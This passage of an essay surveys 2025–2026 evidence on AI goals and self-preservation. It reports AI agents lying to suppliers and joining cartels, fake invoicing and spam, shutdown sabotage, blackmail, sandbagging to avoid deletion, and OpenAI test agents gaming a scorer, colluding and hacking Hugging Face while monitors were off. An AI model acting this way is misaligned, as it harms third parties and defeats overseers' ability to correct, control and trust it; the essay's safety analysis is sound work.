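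In a variant called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026 and describes how the models behaved:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
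| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |

Models often get prices wrong from memory, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but wrote to a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and not received. The competitor matched the false price, which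 saved the model 35 cents a can.

Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice. It wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should hide this from the supplier.

No model was told to lie. The instructions gave one measure of success and left out everything else, which is the mistake Russell warned about. But lying wasn't necessary to do well, since the highest-scoring model never lied, and conduct varied a good deal between versions from the same company. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals, including Opus 5, and soon undercut it. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Honesty declined in OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Sol the first of them that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Developers can evidently change such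 behavior, but a new model won't necessarily behave better.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats. By that estimate, the best model in the table earns only about a quarter of what a skilled person could.

Some models also recognize that they are being tested. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from the benchmark's paper, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A model that treats its suppliers as simulated might lie to them more readily than to people, or might behave better because it expects to be observed.

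The goal had no upper limit on the amount, but it lasted only until the end of the year. Nothing outside the simulation was at stake, and Andon Labs could end a run at any time.

### Real money and real strangers

In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described a test with fewer precautions. Each of seven leading models got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible" over 72 hours.

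An agent running the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Another, running Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them so heavily that one complained publicly. Between them, the agents sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing.

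Most of the agents slept for more than half of the three days, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which was more than each agent had to invest.

This comes closest to what the skeptics said nobody would do. The goal had no fixed amount, the experiment involved real money and real strangers, and the agents had few restrictions. It still had a time limit, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. Anyone who received an invoice before that hadn't agreed to take part.

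Andon Labs ran a more careful version on November 30, called *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses and competed to make the most profit. Each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the ability to start further agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). People weren't allowed to help. The rules required easy refunds and banned cold outreach, which would have ruled out both the spam and the invoices in the earlier test.

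All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, some of them through a site called Santa Picked Up, and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first, with an average loss of $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

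Two other experiments, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, have no closing date. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an agent named Mona that received the café's lease, its budget and full operational authority. A second agent runs the shop. Despite the café's boom, both businesses were losing money by September, partly because of rent and the wages of their human staff, according to technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026).

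### OpenClaw, and what companies sell

ChaosGPT's continuous mode was a curiosity. OpenClaw, free software that spread quickly in early 2026, gave many people something like it for daily use. The program stays on, usually on a computer its owner controls, and prompts the model at regular intervals so that it can act without a new request from the user. It mostly suits ongoing jobs, such as watching an inbox or a calendar, which have no end point but require only a limited amount of work.

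The software doesn't limit owners to such jobs, though. They can give it an open-ended goal, such as "make me money", without any company's approval.

People have deployed these agents with real passwords and accounts. The owner can stop an agent by quitting the program, if they notice in time. The company that supplies the model can also cut off access, unless the owner runs a downloaded model at home. Owners who left their control page open to the internet made it possible for strangers to control the agent too.

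Companies have been more conservative. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's similar agents, called Dots, also work without an end date, but the companies design them for errands rather than for gain and can shut them off for everyone.

The main exception is Andon Labs itself, which now offers Pion, the system behind its experiments, to outsiders through a waiting list. Customers can hand an existing business or a new idea to a persistent agent with email, a phone, a bank account and a browser. According to technews, Andon Labs admits that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. It began this work to find out when AI could acquire resources on its own, because an AI with bad aims could use the money to pursue them.

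The people who gave AI open-ended goals were not mostly fools. One was a prankster, but several were safety researchers, a group LeCun did not consider in his argument. They wanted to find out what would happen before someone less careful did.

### Borrowed goals and weak systems

A skeptic can reply that people supplied every one of these goals and that most of the systems were feeble. People did set every agent's final goal and could switch off every agent, so Andreessen's phrase "controlled by people" holds up fairly well here. But the agents invented the price history and the invoices for imaginary work on their own, and these did the harm, or would have harmed a real supplier. Knowing that a person set the goal may help a court, but that doesn't make the method less harmful.

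The second half is also true for now, at least in business. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee.

But the systems are improving. When Andon Labs began in late 2024, one model tried to contact the FBI after concluding that criminals had hacked its bank account. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit. The record on Vending-Bench 2 has since risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, the best model would need nearly five more years to match the $63,000 strategy, and nobody knows whether the pace will hold. Running a shop also seems to be one of the things agents do worst. They are much better with computers, and an agent can break into a server without being good at running a shop.

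If Andreessen meant that AI doesn't feel desires, he may well be right, and his claim is *true but no answer to the worry*. If he meant that nothing in an AI system steers it toward a result, the claim had *failed* before he published it. The stronger forecast, that no one would give an AI an open-ended goal, has also *failed*, because people have done so, though mostly in experiments and on a small scale. LeCun's version was about a superintelligent machine, so these cases don't show whether it was right.

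Andreessen has since become enthusiastic about agents. His firm has invested in Cognition, which sells an agent that writes software. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 podcast interview in which he counted coding agents and self-improvement among the year's breakthroughs. He also argued that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and contains eight billion people. This argument is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to his earlier comparison of AI to a toaster, and it doesn't depend on AI lacking goals.

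## Experiments on self-preservation that no one programmed

Zador and LeCun argued that machines have no instinct to survive or dominate, which seems to imply that they won't protect themselves or seek power unless somebody designs them to. Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea on commercial language models by giving a model a job, letting it learn that someone is about to shut it down or replace it, and recording what it does.

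In experiments, some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down and some have used blackmail, though nobody programmed them to do either. These results alone don't settle whether the skeptics or their critics were right, because the same behavior can have quite different causes.

### Three causes that look alike

An agent that disables its off switch may have a built-in drive, such as one to survive for its own sake or to dominate. It may be keeping itself on as a means to another goal, as Russell's coffee robot does. Or it may have copied a habit from human writing, in which people cling to life and science-fiction computers fight back.

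Experimenters can tell these causes apart, up to a point, by changing the situation and checking whether the resistance changes with it.

| Change to the experiment | Built-in want | Instrumental subgoal | Copied habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is already finished | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story |
| Resisting no longer helps the job | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story |
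| The agent faces deletion, not just a restriction | Resists more | Resists more only if the job suffers more | Probably resists more |
| The AI has another name, or has learned from other stories | No change | No change | Changes |

A real model's behavior may have several of these causes. It may also have none of them, and the model may simply misjudge which of two orders its user cares about more.

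### The shutdown script

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. In the setup described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a model solved a list of math problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

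OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the whole experiment covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials.

When Palisade told the models in the user's instructions to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". In some versions of the experiment, resistance reached 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Resistance also depended on where in the prompt Palisade placed the instruction.

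Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their answers, suspected that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team wrote clearer instructions, which put the shutdown first and explained how to comply. All three models it tested then complied every time, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time in a control where the shutdown notice arrived only after the model had submitted its answers.

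That last control is strong evidence against a wish to survive, though not against an instrumental subgoal, because a model that wished to survive would resist being switched off after the quiz as much as during it. LeCun had expected that a robot would not resist being switched off once it had delivered its coffee, and the models behaved the same way after the quiz. Palisade's researchers seem to accept this reading, since they titled the 2026 journal version of their work *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

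The dispute over unclear instructions is therefore partly about labels. A model that stays on to finish its problems, when its instructions don't make clear which order matters more, has followed the logic of Omohundro's chess robot. DeepMind's clearer instructions acted much like a safeguard term and worked very well, but somebody had to notice the problem before writing them. Thorstad also objects that the task involved no serious harm, that it was only one task, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one of the 13 models.

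### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down at 5 p.m. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor 96% of the time. Silicon Canals points out that this figure comes from a constructed test, not ordinary conversations. Anthropic tested 16 models and found, in a passage Willison quotes, that models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

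Some of the models' written reasoning resembled the argument in Omohundro's talk. One model, given the goal of serving American interests, wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it should use the affair. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model can write a persuasive argument for almost anything it has started to do.

In some versions of the experiment, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, and in others the model faced only replacement. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that either condition was enough to produce harmful acts. A goal conflict alone led models to leak confidential documents, as one would expect of an instrumental subgoal. Harmful acts under the threat of replacement alone are harder to explain that way, because a competent successor can pursue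 an unchanged goal just as well, which leaves the old model little reason to resist being replaced.

The model may also have treated the scenario as a story. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. So the model wasn't just trying to please testers. But the experimenters didn't control what the model wrote, and a model playing a desperate character would presumably also write that the situation was real.

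### What the chimpanzees taught

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, after which funding for the field collapsed.

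Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming AI had similar faults. They said it relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models as "willing" or "pretending" without good grounds. They objected in particular to the blackmail scenario because its designers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario showed that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often one would in a less contrived setting.

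They also proposed a control in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and might waver between them. They argued that this is formally the same as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would report it as a threat to humanity. If models waver equally in both cases, their resistance to shutdown has nothing to do with survival.

This is a fair criticism of most of the work published by mid-2025. The critics wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. Several experiments in 2026 included the kind of controls they had called for.

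### When resisting stops being useful

An instrumental subgoal should disappear when it no longer serves the goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to cover a shortfall in a cloud computing budget and could take credits from another team without approval. In others, it could tamper with controls that were about to either end a training run or shut down the machine it was using. Ten models did every task in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs in total. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

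Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when the rules allowed it and it helped with the task, but only once when it was allowed and didn't help. When the rules forbade the shortcut, closing off the approved procedure raised the number of runs in which agents took it from 4 in 210 to 37. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, and adding language about existential stakes made almost none.

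This is the clearest evidence so far for an instrumental subgoal. The agents' behavior varied with how useful the shortcut was but not with how dramatic the scenario was, whereas a habit copied from science fiction should respond to drama. A reviewer also checked 83 clear cases and found that the agents had tried the approved procedure first in 74.

However, the evidence is narrower than the tables of results suggest. In the budget task, one of three that produced most of the cases, models borrowed another team's credits, which is a way of acquiring resources but isn't self-preservation. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that any model was planning strategically against its users.

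### Interrupting ordinary work

Results from contrived scenarios can be checked against ordinary ones. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents doing routine programming. The requests gave mundane reasons, such as a canceled task or a production failure that needed the computing power. The researchers tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

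The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. When they failed to stop, they usually carried on with the work, sometimes after asking for a delay, which is much less serious than blackmail. These rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's, because the models and the definition of resistance were different. But they support the suspicion that the most alarming figures come from the most artificial scenarios.

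Biyani and colleagues also tested a kind of unclear instruction that Palisade had not. An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task may not know whether its operator wrote it or a stranger inserted it. In the main experiment, the agent could check a digital signature. Without that check, failures to stop on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. Doubt about who is giving the order evidently explains many of these failures.

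Doubting a stop request is often reasonable, since a company might not want an agent that anyone can switch off by editing a spreadsheet. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 of them, while Fable 5 obeyed one.

Doubt about whether a request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures. On the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures, or roughly 180 cases in 21,000, came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some agents said that they were putting the task first or were nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was authentic and then asked for a delay because it hadn't yet submitted its fix. An agent that had developed avoiding shutdown as an instrumental subgoal would behave this way, but so would a conscientious employee trying to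 finish a task at the end of the day.

### The agent's own fate

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to decide on a software upgrade twice, using the same performance scores. Each model played the system already in use the first time and the proposed replacement the second time. The researchers counted a bias toward self-preservation when the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second. Most models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in only 3.5%.

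The models could have been arguing for whichever side they were assigned, as a lawyer would, rather than trying to preserve themselves. To check, the researchers had the models judge the same upgrades as outsiders. The recommendations models made as the replacement mostly matched those they made as outsiders, but in the most biased models, the recommendations made as the old system often did not. So those models distorted the evidence mainly when defending a position they already held. Even then, the prompt defined the "self" they were defending, so the results fit a copied habit at least as well as a real wish to survive.

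Zhang and colleagues came closer to what Summerfield had asked for. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself and then stays silent. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent finds a fault in its own dose checks and has to file a report that will lead to its deactivation. Fifteen models showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those episodes the step the person needed never happened.

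The definition is broad, covering arguing and stalling as well as sabotage. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many employers would prefer. The matched pairs are more useful than the overall rate because the two scenarios in each pair involve the same decision and differ only in who or what would be worse off.

| What the agent did | One version | Rate | Other version | Rate |
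|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a knowledge test on purpose | A high score leads to its deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
| Mislabeled examples for training a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another AI or a person | 7% |
| Kept or copied memory it should have deleted | The memory holds a clinic's only notes | 54% | It holds no such notes | 10% |
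| Protected a service from a cost cut | The service is an ordinary tool | 64% | The service is the agent | 51% |

The top two rows are hard to reconcile with the dessert argument. The agents faced the same decision each time but cheated more when their own future depended on it. In the other two rows, resistance had little to do with the agent itself. Agents protected a clinic's patients, and protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. An experimenter who ran only the version with the agent would have reported a 51% rate of self-preservation.

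Zhang and colleagues also changed one pressure at a time. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restriction, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When they arranged for someone else to cover the work, the share citing the task fell by half and the share citing their own fate didn't change. An agent that protects itself only to finish its job has no reason to resist once the job is safe, so self-preservation as a subgoal of the assigned task explains the resistance of agents that cited the task much better than that of agents that cited their own fate. The reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones, but here agents gave each reason less often when the threat it referred to was reduced.

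Models resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of episodes, more than for any other decision and much more often than they resisted a shutdown. This was the closest the experiment came to power-seeking, though it involved keeping power an agent already had. Nothing in these results suggests that a model wanted power over people for its own sake, but none of these experiments was designed to look for a dominance drive, so they can't rule one out.

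### An instinct learned from books

Evolution made people afraid to die, people wrote about that fear, and companies trained language models on the writing. If the models have copied the fear, or at least the behavior that goes with it, then Zador and LeCun were right that the instinct came from evolution but overlooked that machines could learn it from human writing.

Anthropic's researchers now favor an explanation of this kind for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included nothing about acting through email or other tools. They think the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction stories usually go.

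Researchers tested whether an AI's name affects its behavior by changing the name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under randomly chosen names than when it was called Claude, though it still behaved badly as Claude. The goal and the chance to achieve it were the same, so the name shouldn't have mattered if the model behaved badly only as a means to its goal. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

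This is good evidence that a model's training text affects whether it blackmails people. It doesn't prove that the text was the original cause, since good stories might also restrain a model that had independently reasoned that blackmail was useful. None of these researchers ran the cleaner test of comparing an ordinary model with one trained from scratch without stories about rebellious machines.

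Training on text can teach a model self-preservation when someone intends it to. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on single answers defending the model's continued operation, for example by arguing that a shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then also defended themselves in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement.

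Later training also matters, so imitation of old books probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that more training on human feedback made them express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, a result cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Questionnaire answers are poor evidence of what a model will do, but human feedback comes from people, as the books do, so evolution may influence models through both.

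Imitation could also explain why models sometimes protect each other. University of California researchers who found such behavior suggested that models may have learned it from accounts of people protecting loved ones or strangers (Fortune, 2026). They also mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity", which fits poorly with the agents that took extra steps to save an ordinary tool.

The Next Web (2026) argues that blackmail does the same harm whether an AI is only playing a villain or has aims of its own, though a skeptic might find the first explanation comforting. The remedy does depend on the cause. Better stories and broader safety training may remove a copied habit, but an instrumental subgoal can return whenever a capable agent has a job that a shutdown would interrupt.

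The experiments haven't found a drive to dominate, and several results count against a general wish to survive. But the idea that a machine won't protect itself unless someone builds that in has failed. Anthropic didn't design its models to blackmail anyone, and it has worked hard to stop them from doing so.

### Newer models

That effort has succeeded on the original test, where every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero, according to The Next Web. The earliest zeros are less impressive than the later ones because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

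For later models, Anthropic relied on material that looked nothing like the test, including conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. In experiments on Sonnet 4, a small set of these conversations worked as well as a set of practice scenarios 28 times as large. Examples that explained why an action was right worked much better than examples that only showed the action.

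Other tests show no steady improvement from one generation to the next. In the role-swap experiment, the rate rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.1 to 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the rate fell from 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did considerably worse than Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation as Haiku 5.5, had one of the lowest rates. The differences between developers and models are much larger than any trend, which suggests that training choices matter more than intelligence.

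Newer models also override people in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated research project that included an experiment the agents had objected to. Most of the models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, and nearly all of those models told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in almost every run and often kept it secret. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures, so their rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The agents objected to what the experiment would do to another model and were not protecting themselves.

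## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

Most of the laboratory experiments were set at fictional companies, but in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked a real one, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had given the agents an unrelated job and took more than a week to find out what they were doing.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent got a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had gotten in. The instructions allowed no other method, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The task was bounded because an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer.

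Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

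### From an impossible task to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a message asking the others for ideas. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they got the flags, so they could have submitted them and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scoring worked.

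Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared computers or passwords more generally. The counts are rough, because an AI sorted the reasoning and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another, which had done much to make the attack possible, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

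### The second break-in, and how it ended

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process shut them down, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the attack three days later.

Meanwhile, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. Between July 13 and 19, they gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. According to OpenAI, they also reached cloud secrets, a term that covers passwords and access keys.

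OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on July 19. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21. It then restricted access to the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team had seen an agent using a similar message board during training in late May. In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed an internal service, and the security team's repairs happened to erase the board. The people in charge of the repairs didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so testing resumed, and agents soon built a new board.

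### A subgoal that was strong and useless

LeCun argued in 2019 that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in drives do. This case is strong evidence against that claim. Nobody had given the agents any interest in Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test, and they reasoned that they had to fool the scorer to pass and had to learn how it worked to fool it. This subgoal was several steps removed from the task, but it outweighed both their instructions and the doubts they wrote down. Two-thirds of the sampled agents also aimed to get access that might be useful for many purposes, which is close to what Bostrom meant by acquiring resources.

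The subgoal was also useless, since the agents already had answers that would have passed. Someone who based predictions on what would help the agents would not have expected an attack on Hugging Face. Omohundro's argument is usually about machines that reason well, but a machine that reasons well from a false belief can do just as much harm.

LeCun could argue that the model had a built-in drive of a kind to probe other systems. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. By July, the model may have been probing other systems out of habit whenever a task was hard. But no engineer chose to give it that habit. The probing started as a means to a higher score, and reinforcement learning strengthened it because it worked.

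Neither account describes a wish for power over people. The evidence on survival also mostly favors Zador and LeCun, since some agents deliberately ended or endangered their own runs to get information for the others. Most of these agents had little computing budget left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget hesitated because stopping would forfeit its chance to pass, but agreed after deciding that this chance was close to zero. Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching robot would likewise have a reason to stay switched on only while it could still fetch the coffee.

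Unlike the coffee robot, which wouldn't help other robots fetch their coffee, these agents helped one another, even though this often set back their own tasks somewhat. OpenAI thinks they had generalized from training that taught agents to work in teams. The usual argument about subgoals concerns a single agent with a fixed goal, so it doesn't cover agents that take on each other's goals.

### The brakes OpenAI left off

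In LeCun's comparison with a car, OpenAI had brakes but hadn't fitted most of them for this test. The models it sells run with safety instructions and filters, and a second model can review risky actions. OpenAI relaxed these protections in the evaluation to find out what the models could do. It also had software that monitored the written reasoning of many agents for signs of trouble, but didn't use it in these tests.

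OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The first estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for.

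LeCun was partly right about brakes, but he didn't account for competent people having a good reason to remove them. A company can't learn how dangerous a model is by testing only a restrained version, and testing an unrestrained one is itself dangerous if the containment fails.

He also expected people to add new safeguards when a machine misbehaved, and OpenAI has done so. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

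The extra training and monitoring matter because the ExploitGym agents had a written rule about which method to use and broke it. A rule has an effect only if training makes the model follow it or outside software enforces it. OpenAI's new measures are good evidence that a large developer wants safeguards, as LeCun expected, but they don't yet show that the safeguards work.

### Under whose command

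Zador and LeCun's prediction that robots "will remain under our command" was about superintelligent machines, so it is still untested. But OpenAI says these much weaker agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents took direction from one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work to others. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't involve those systems. Then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent wrote that authorization had arrived and went ahead.

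Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the agents escaped OpenAI's control. That is accurate for the days when nobody at the company knew about the attack. OpenAI lost control only temporarily, because it could still end the runs and did so once it understood what was happening. But the ability to end runs doesn't help while a company sees no reason to use it, and the July 12 halt that removed the attack's coordinators seems not to have been prompted by anyone noticing the attack.

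### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants a court order against those practices, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

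In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had already acknowledged that it ran the test with reduced safeguards and without its reasoning monitors running. It disputes that it hid its failures, and points to its technical report, its stronger safeguards and the outside investigation. It also objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

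The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. The seven questions they agreed on with the company did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. They couldn't run the main model. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have given them too charitable a picture. Some LessWrong commenters thought the terms were too restrictive for the investigation to count as independent. The investigators wrote that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

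### An ordinary security failure?

Some people don't think the incident involved a rogue AI. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, argues that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them allowed. On this view, OpenAI told programs to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, left the monitoring off and put them in an insecure environment. Etzioni's account also pointed toward human error. A reader on LessWrong wanted ExploitGym retired because impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat.

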